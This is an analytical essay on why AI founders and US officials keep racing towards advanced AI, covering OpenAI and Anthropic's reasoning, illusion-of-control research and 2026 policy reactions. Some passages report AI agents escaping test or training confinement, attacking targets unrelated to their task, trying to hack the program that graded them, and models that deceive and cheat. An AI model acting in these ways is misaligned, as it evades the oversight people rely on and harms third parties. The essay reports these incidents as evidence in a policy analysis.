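By 2017 the founders' fears about AGI extended to one another. That July OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk a plan that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later, according to Longview Investigations' *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, Musk was urging a room of US governors to regulate AI. That autumn Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk about his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared this fear, so it would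 be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, but nobody in this exchange doubted that OpenAI should build AGI.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed itself to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried about a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise binds OpenAI only if it judges a rival to be safe, and the founders' letters suggest they rarely judged anyone safe. *Our principles* (Altman,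 2026), published in April, contains no such promise. Altman wrote that no AI laboratory "can ensure a good future alone" and expected periods of working with other AGI projects.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI out of the same distrust and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and added, "we aren't confident it will go well". Anthropic's main reason for working at the frontier was that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them.

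### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning in these documents has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very capable AI whether or not we do.
2. Some builders would be safer than others.
3. We are among the safer ones.
4. So we should build it, and preferably lead.

The third step depends on self-confidence. Anyone can assess the first two from the outside, and a person who accepts them could still join the safest existing company or lobby for laws. One commenter in *OpenAI Email Archives* thinks that people like Musk and Altman would have found a reason to start their own project no matter who ran Google's, and points out that founders rarely explore joining someone else's project to improve it.

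The fourth step also assumes, though the founders seldom say so, that a newcomer's extra care outweighs the extra haste it encourages in the others. An example with invented numbers shows how easily the balance between the two can shift. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a founder stays out, and a founder who joins has a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

| Case | Risk if the founder wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
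|---|---|---|---|
| Founder stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Founder joins, is twice as safe, rivals hurry a little | 10% | 22% | 18% |
| The same, but the founder is only slightly safer | 18% | 22% | 20.7% |
| The founder is twice as safe, but rivals hurry a lot | 10% | 26% | 20.7% |

Joining makes the world safer in the second row. It makes the world more dangerous in the third, where the founder has overestimated their own care, and in the fourth, where they have underestimated their effect on rivals. If rivals hurry as little as in the second row, joining is worthwhile only if the founder keeps their own risk below 16%.

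The founders' argument is stronger than its critics often allow. Its first step, that others will build advanced AI anyway, looked reasonable in 2015, when Google already had DeepMind, and looks better now that several companies in more than one country are building it. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail, "so we have to get it right". The second step, that developers' choices affect the danger, is hard to deny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place.

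A founder can take the third step without vanity. It only requires being safer than whoever would otherwise hold that place in the race, and a founder who has read the arguments has some claim to be safer than one who hasn't.

Amodei's version of the fourth step, which he calls the Race to the Top, doesn't even require winning. A company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market forces to spread them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In the table's terms, a company that never finished first could still do good by cutting its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%. A defender could add that the September call for a slowdown got worldwide attention because people running leading AI companies made it.

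But Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works better when the company setting the example is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others into two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first doesn't make up for the second, because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

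Some evidence suggests that the bargain shifts over time. When Anthropic released its Claude model in 2023, a commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, then releasing models that the company described as advancing the frontier. Both accounts are second-hand, and Amodei openly acknowledges the tension in his essay. Still, a safety-minded company that holds back has less influence and a weaker business, so it will always have reasons to move to the front.

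The national version of the argument has the same weak point. Amodei holds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage.

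### Experiments on the illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer reported six studies of how people behave when the outcome depends on chance. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and some chose their ticket while others were given one. When later asked what they would sell for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another, people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent, who was an actor. They bet about 50% more when he seemed awkward and badly dressed than when he seemed confident. Langer concluded that choice, competition and other features of games of skill lead people to treat luck as if it were skill.

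The card game resembles the founders' situation in that people felt more confident against a rival they thought little of. In AI, however, a rival's competence affects the outcome.

Evidence for the illusion of control is mixed. In 1996 Paul Presson and Victor Benassi combined 53 experiments and found the illusion across many of them, but noted that few had measured whether people believed they could affect the outcome rather than predict it. Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing the lottery result in 1995, and the economists Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto found no sign of the illusion in 2016 in tasks with real money at stake. In 2011 Francesca Gino, Don Moore and a colleague found that people with little control overestimated it, while people with a lot of control tended to underestimate it.

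Nathanael Fast and colleagues asked in 2009 whether power strengthens the illusion of control. In their first experiment, 38 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a neutral subject. They could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 69% of the neutral group and 58% of those who had recalled lacking it. In a second experiment, people assigned to play a manager felt more control than those assigned to play a subordinate over results that no manager could determine, and were more optimistic as a result.

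This evidence is suggestive but thin. Each group had about a dozen students, so the difference between the powerful and neutral groups reflects the choices of just four people. Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis, among others, have criticised experiments of this kind because asking people to write about having power hints at how the researcher expects them to behave. No large, direct replication of the die experiment seems to exist. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing to roll the die themselves, so their choice may show that they like taking part more than that they believe they can control the outcome.

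A survey of founders is more relevant, though it concerns commercial success, not safety. Arnold Cooper and colleagues reported in 1988 that, of nearly 3,000 Americans who had recently become business owners, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% said the same of businesses like theirs. Founders of AI companies seem to think about safety in much the same way. DeepMind's founders included people who worried about AI. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, Anthropic's left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023. They can't all have been right that the world needed a safer company than the ones it had. But people who start companies may be unusually confident to begin with, in which case power did not make them so.

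None of this shows that any particular founder is wrong. AI developers have far more control over their models than a gambler has over a die, and going by Gino's result, they might even underestimate that control. But a gambler sees how the die lands, while nobody can check an estimate of how well a company would control a superintelligence until one exists, so founders could stay overconfident for years without finding out. They did get some feedback in the summer of 2026, when agents that were supposedly confined to tests got out.

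### The change of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", warned against thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way, and wrote that he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". By June he was asking for binding regulation of the most advanced models, comparable to the testing that aviation authorities require of aircraft. In an essay of 12 September, he went further and asked companies to improve their models more slowly.

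Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He was struck by how the agents behaved as a group, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

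He also explained why he had once rejected a pause and now wanted to slow down. He thought companies would have had no good use for extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the faults that matter. Studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

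The plan has three steps with different conditions:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
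- The United States and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Musk and Hassabis backed him, as did Altman, though with a different emphasis. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Altman saying that companies did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman was as worried about a few people monopolising AI as about losing control of it.

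On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint, on how capable AI becomes as well as how fast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the wish to keep people in charge was their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where that limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that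 broke the rules.

OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar idea in 2023, that companies might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They changed their position more on what to do if they could not keep control. In 2023 they concluded that they had to get superintelligence right because nobody could stop it. In 2026 they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage in which they also wrote that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were "perfectly aligned". If that is true, who builds it matters much less, and the argument in Altman's 2015 email loses most of its force.

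### Why they changed their minds

If financial stakes alone explained how these men responded to the warnings, all of them would have rejected an industry-wide slowdown, as Jensen Huang did. Amodei would have been among the quietest, since his company was preparing to sell shares. But financial stakes could still explain support for a slowdown that does companies little harm because they all slow down together, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

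Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the proposals do more than preserve that advantage. He studies technology executives' manifestos and believes Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which he thinks was winning the race. The plan would require competitors to adopt the testing Anthropic already does and leave the industry to regulate itself. He especially doubts the evaluators, because they would depend on an AI company that paid them as well as its own staff and would end up applying for jobs there if it paid them a fifth as much. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

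Competitive interest explains the plan's design better than it explains the change of mind. A leading company gains by locking in the current ranking, but Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind by Karpf's account, also supported the plan. If companies that are behind support a slowdown to get time to catch up, then competitive interest would lead every company to support one at any time, and it doesn't explain why they waited until September 2026.

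Public pressure fits the timing better. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, in a week when extinction was headline news, and executives who expect regulation have reason to help write it. But Amodei had asked for binding rules in June, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed their employees' July statement about the means to slow down. Pressure may have determined when he published and how widely his rivals agreed, but he was already moving in that direction.

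Falling confidence explains the most. Both of Amodei's reasons date from the summer, and one is a failure of control, which should change the mind of someone whose optimism rested on control. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The claim about cost comes from the company itself, but a pause in training is harder to explain as public relations than an essay is.

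The leaders seem less confident that anybody can keep control at the present speed, but they still trust themselves more than their rivals. In November Amodei still described stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", and thought that the right choices could make the risks very small. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he named no test for deciding that. None of the leaders who called for a slowdown offered to leave the work to a safer company.

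## The White House and security agencies

Many government officials want to keep developing AI, perhaps because their jobs make them answerable for the country if a rival overtakes it. Confidence in their own engineering can't be the reason, since few of them build AI. If their jobs are the reason, we would expect a president or security adviser to treat a warning about AI as news of a capability their country must have, whatever their party, wealth or private feelings.

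### Why a job might shape what officials hear

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known argument that officials' posts shape their opinions. In a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), he asked why the United States and the Soviet Union acted as they did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that governments consist of large organisations with their own routines, and that policy often comes out of bargaining among officials with different duties. Most accounts missed much of this because they treated each government as a single person weighing its options. Allison summed up the idea with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". The same missiles could look like a list of targets to a general and a problem with allies to a diplomat.

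Stephen Krasner replied in 1972 that presidents choose most senior officials and decide whose advice they hear, so posts matter only as much as the president lets them. Some positions taken in the Cuban missile crisis are also hard to explain by post. Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, preferred a naval blockade to an immediate air strike, while Douglas Dillon, who ran the Treasury, wanted the strike. In 1992 Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected that Allison had stated his models too loosely for anyone to tell what they predict. The saying that where you stand depends on where you sit is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, so it helps only if we decide in advance what each post should lead its holder to want.

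Allison's theory concerns officials inside one government. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, explained in 1978 why two governments might race even if neither wants to. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one country builds up its forces as a precaution, its neighbour can't be sure of the motive and does the same, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. John Herz had named this the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. He thought states could cooperate more easily if they could spot cheating early and being cheated did them little harm.

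AI that finds flaws in software comes close to the worst case, since the same model can help an owner fix a flaw or an intruder exploit it. An essay reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2025) applies the idea to technology in general. It argues that a country that develops a technology as fast as it can forces its competitors to follow, even if its own citizens suffer, while a country that declines lets a less scrupulous rival overtake it. The essay quotes Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, who write that America's adversaries will not pause to debate whether to develop such technology. Palantir sells software to armed forces, so both men profit when officials believe this.

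Jervis's dilemma arises between states that mostly want to be safe. If China's leaders intend to dominate other countries, American haste may be sensible, and reassurance would not remove the need for it. Much of the disagreement about AI policy in Washington stems from officials' different views of which kind of rival China is.

### Vance and the question of a pause

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years. At its turning point, a small group must decide whether to slow down a dangerous AI project with a Chinese competitor close behind. The scenario has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about it for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*,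 and within days Douthat was interviewing Vice President JD Vance in Rome.

Vance said he had read the paper and was worried. In Metacast's transcript of the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he was fairly relaxed about jobs, pointing out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. He was more troubled that lonely teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to people. He also thought the world could soon have "no cybersecurity", so that bank accounts would no longer be safe.

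Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that the People's Republic of China (PRC) might not pause if the US did, which could leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

This is close to what the role explanation predicts. Vance treated a pause as a question about what China would do, without disputing the danger or calling a pause absurd. His willingness to discuss one at all was some way from the usual starting point in Washington, where officials have spent a decade worrying about China. Some readers of "AI 2027" still saw his answer as a failure for the scenario, because he had read it and still thought first of the race.

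In the worked example, the better choice depends on the answer to his question. Going on was worth −8.2 to the official (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100), and holding back alone was worth −15. Suppose the official thinks China would match an American pause with probability q. Holding back is then worth −15(1 − q), which is better than −8.2 once q exceeds about 45%. If an unmatched pause would also leave the world facing a 9% chance of catastrophe from Chinese AI, the threshold rises to about 66%. An official who puts q below that should go on, even if he fully accepts the danger. An official who could check what China was doing might reasonably put q higher. Kokotajlo's team has tried to address this difficulty in a later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

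Vance also told Douthat that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and that the Catholic Church was. He seemed to be leaving the competition to his own office and the moral questions to the pope. When Pope Leo published an encyclical that dealt with AI in 2026, Vance said he was glad, according to a news report reposted by intuitivefred888 (2026). An Anthropic co-founder had appeared with the pope while the administration was in a bitter dispute with the company. On 2 September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that he had told a Christian podcaster he was uneasy about certain uses of AI. His tone differed from that of the administration, which promotes data centres and deregulation.

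Vance sounds worried as a Catholic and confident as vice president, which is what we would expect if the post shapes the opinion. There are at least two other possible explanations. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his half-sceptical manner an act, and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. His earlier career as a venture capitalist may also matter, since venture capitalists tend to like productivity. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* complained that he talked to Douthat about jobs "like a VC rather than like a politician from Ohio".

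### Three answers to the September warnings

President Trump dismissed fears of extinction on Thursday 10 September 2026, two days before Amodei's essay (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). That Sunday, in Ireland, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". On Monday he joined Nvidia's Jensen Huang by phone for five minutes while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump said, and the robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, 2026, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*).

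These remarks address different questions, though they can sound like a single refusal. An official can accept that AI is dangerous and race to develop it anyway, deny the danger, or distrust the people who warn about it.

| Response | Example from September 2026 | Part of the worked example | What should change the speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the danger and race | Trump saying that winning would help to deal with the risks | r is large | Good evidence that China would slow down too |
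| Deny the danger | Trump saying that robots will not take over | p is close to zero | AI escaping human control and doing serious damage |
| Distrust the people who warn | Vance and Sacks questioning the companies' motives | p is uncertain, because its sources are suspect | The same warning from people with nothing to gain |

The role explanation directly predicts only the decision to race, since an official who thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't need a rival as a reason to go on. But the job could encourage denial indirectly, because someone whose duty is to win has a motive to believe that winning is safe. Jervis argued in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Trump both denied the danger and cited a rival within two days, so it's hard to say which reason he was acting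 on.

Trump also wrote on his social network that the only safeguard AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His trust in himself, like founders' trust in their own laboratories, fits the explanation that elites see opportunity because they are confident they can control AI.

Vance no longer talked about what a pause would mean. He told reporters that any technology carries risks but "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything". According to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026), he found it a little weird that leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

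David Sacks made the fullest case against the companies. A technology investor and formerly Trump's "AI czar", he now co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology. He thought Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to hold back its rivals. He added that AI developers had a selfish reason to slow down, because they would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But he did not deny the danger. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, and he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Superville and Tang quote his advice that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it".

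A company that stops alone faces the same problem as Vance's country. Sacks would be right if each company had only its own risk to consider, and he had a point about the steps companies could take by themselves, since Altman thought they could begin without an antitrust exemption. But the companies kept asking for outside limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

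Trump and Sacks distrusted the companies for incompatible reasons. Sacks thought regulation would protect them from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that it was a hoax. If he was right about the effect, the companies were speaking against their own interest, which people usually take as a sign of sincerity.

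Distrust of the companies' motives also applies to only some of the people who gave warnings. Coxon had given up his job, and the 400 scientists who appealed for global oversight in October were outside the companies. An official with no other objection should have found these warnings harder to dismiss.

### What the three men thought before

The role explanation predicts that people change their views when they take up a post. As a candidate in February 2024, Trump told Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing around, because nobody had a real solution to it. Two and a half years later, as president, he called the danger a hoax. The change seems to fit this prediction, but two facts complicate it. Much of what alarmed him in 2024 was fake video, and he had just seen one of himself endorsing a product. His tone had also begun to change before he won the election. Sacks held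 a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June 2024, and soon afterwards Trump told a podcaster how much electricity America would need to beat China in AI.

Vance was suspicious of the companies before he became vice president. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he said that heads of large technology companies often came to talk about the terrible dangers of AI, and he worried that hasty rules would help the companies already in the lead. He made a similar point as vice president in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The Trojan horse idea of 2026 was therefore an old one, and his present role doesn't explain it. The job better explains his worry that China would refuse to pause, although a senator could easily have had the same worry.

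Sacks's opinions have not changed since he stopped being AI czar, which may suggest that the post did not produce them. But he still has an advisory role, and it may be too soon to tell. Money may also explain his opinions. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in more than 400 companies with links to AI, an account he disputed.

This is consistent with Krasner's argument that presidents appoint people who already agree with them. Officials can therefore share an opinion that did not come from their jobs. That makes it hard to learn much from the statements of three politicians, and the behaviour of whole agencies may be a better guide.

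### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Its hacking ability came from its general skill at writing and changing code, without special training, and it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company kept the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

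Unlike Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, this one was mainly about the people who might get hold of the model, and nobody was predicting extinction. But it is a good test of how officials react when a company tells them its product is dangerous.

The government's relations with Anthropic were bad at the time. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk", which forces military contractors to drop a supplier. Trump had told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though a court had put his order on hold.

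Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that on 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Within a week, officials had gone from warning banks about Mythos to encouraging them to use it to look for their own weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were all testing it.

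Government agencies also wanted Anthropic's AI. On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes an official who said that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was already using Mythos, although the agency is part of the Pentagon.

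| Body | Main duty | Response to Mythos in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Keeping the financial system stable | Warned the banks, then sought access |
| National Security Agency | Electronic spying and protecting government secrets | Used the model despite the Pentagon's label |
| Pentagon | Fighting wars | Kept trying to cut the company off |
| Commerce Department's AI standards centre | Testing advanced models | Reportedly tested it |
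| CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | Protecting infrastructure such as power plants | Got a briefing but no access |
| White House | Setting policy for all of them | Negotiated access for agencies and opposed it for more companies |

Allison would have predicted most of this. The Treasury worried about banks, the intelligence agencies wanted a tool for finding ways into computers, and their needs outweighed the quarrel. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security or, in the wrong hands, harm it. Krasner's objection looks weaker here, because agencies pursued a product that the president had told them to drop, but they were hardly defying him, since the court had suspended his order and his own chief of staff was hosting the talks. Axios'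 *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's label.

An army should want the most powerful tool available, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon wanted the company's models without conditions. It was asking for more than the other agencies were, and it punished the company for refusing.

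CISA's lack of access is harder to explain, because its duty is to protect the systems that Mythos put at risk. By Allison's reasoning, it should have been first in the queue. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff and that Trump wanted to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. The article leaves open whether this turmoil caused the delay. Whatever the reason, CISA, which defends power plants, did not have the model even though an intelligence agency did. An agency's duty may determine what its officials want, but what it gets also depends heavily on its money and its standing with the president.

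Then Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The company denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "compute is not a constraint". Less than two weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) had described an administration seeking wider access for itself. If officials really thought capacity was short, each new company would have left less of it for the government.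 The White House was treating Mythos rather like a scarce weapon, which a government wants to have but not to spread.

In June 2026 the administration went further and blocked two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared people could get round the safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that it had to use export control laws, since the United States had no AI safety law. In September Trump boasted about such interventions in one of the posts in which he dismissed the need for guardrails, writing that his administration had stopped people like Amodei "from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'".

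The president who called the danger a hoax had kept a model off the market for being too dangerous. These positions are consistent if he was worried about what an enemy or a criminal could do with AI, and thought that AI acting on its own was science fiction. Vance had described AI in a similar way in 2025, when he compared it to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and a wonderful tool in the right ones. That comparison leaves out the possibility that AI could act against its owner. Karnofsky worried that security officials would take "dangerous" to mean only dangerous in the wrong hands.

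Anthropic helped them hear it that way. After the meeting with Wiles, its spokesperson listed the priorities it shared with the government as cybersecurity, "America's lead in the AI race, and AI safety". One unfriendly official thought the company was using its "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and succeeding. A company that needs security officials' goodwill has a reason to put its warnings in terms of the AI race, which gives the officials even less reason to think about loss of control.

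### Other governments and the other party

Trump's personality is so unusual that it alone could explain his reaction. Comparing him with people who had similar duties elsewhere helps separate the effect of his personality from that of his duties.

The little-known news site Claw Times reported that, after the Mythos announcement, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada also met their countries' major banks about the model, and German regulators began to examine it. If this is right, financial regulators responded in much the same way under governments that had nothing to do with Trump. Powell, who called the Wall Street meeting with Bessent, was a frequent target of Trump's insults. Party and personality evidently mattered little to how those in charge of banks reacted.

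In September, China's government was in the position most like Trump's. It had the same reason to fear falling behind, despite a different ruling party and a very different leader. Yet Washington and Beijing had both been preparing to talk about AI safety since before Coxon resigned. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping was tentatively due to meet Trump in Washington on 24 September, and that the two governments might discuss watching for AI-directed cyberattacks and sharing information between their laboratories. So while Trump was talking about a hoax, his officials were preparing to discuss the risks with the rival he wanted to beat. The role explanation is consistent with this, because an official who fears falling behind loses nothing if both sides hold back together.

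The role explanation does not predict light regulation at home. China's government is in the same race, yet since 2023 it has required companies to submit many AI services for security assessment before offering them to the public. Those rules are aimed more at controlling what chatbots tell people than at superintelligence, but they show that a government can want to win the race and still require its companies to get approval before releasing products.

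Joe Biden's administration is also a useful comparison because his advisers held the same posts as Trump's. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A few weeks later the administration restricted the sale of such chips to China. But Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in his first days back in office, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Officials of both parties wanted to stay ahead of China, as the role explanation predicts. They disagreed about how closely to supervise American companies, and party seems to explain that disagreement better than role.

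### Donors, growth and a sincere judgement about China

Campaign money is an obvious alternative to the role explanation. Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025. A president who followed his largest donors' wishes might be expected to go easy on AI companies, and until 2026 Trump did. But by September both men's companies were asking for a slowdown, and he rejected it. Other supporters still wanted speed, including Huang, whose company helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom. Since the donors disagreed, donations can't explain why he took one side, though they may well have helped set the policy of light regulation he was defending.

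Economic growth is a stronger candidate. Trump believes that light regulation supercharges the economy, according to Garekar, and the warnings came less than two months before the midterm elections. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* that American officials are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict. This would explain why Trump could say on the same Sunday that guardrails were possible, that the dangers would not happen and that America had to win, since each remark served a different aim.

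The same policy usually serves both economic growth and the race with China, but the two goals can conflict when an American company wants to sell China something useful. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. If he is right, the sales also help America in the race. Amodei and many security specialists think he is plainly wrong, and Nvidia's revenue gave Trump a good reason to prefer Sacks's argument. The decision suggests that beating China was not Trump's only concern.

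It's also possible that these officials simply judge, on the evidence, that China would not stop and that a world run on Chinese AI would be worse than the risks of going fast. Amodei, who holds no public office, believes something close to this. An outside observer can't easily tell a sincere judgement from the influence of a post, because both lead to the same policy and both feel like conviction to the official. The difference should show if the evidence changes. If China accepted inspections, an official who sincerely feared China would have much less reason to race, while one whose standing depended on winning might find new objections. The views of people who have left security posts, and no longer have a duty to win, could also help tell the two apart.

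## Legislators, local officials and retired security officials

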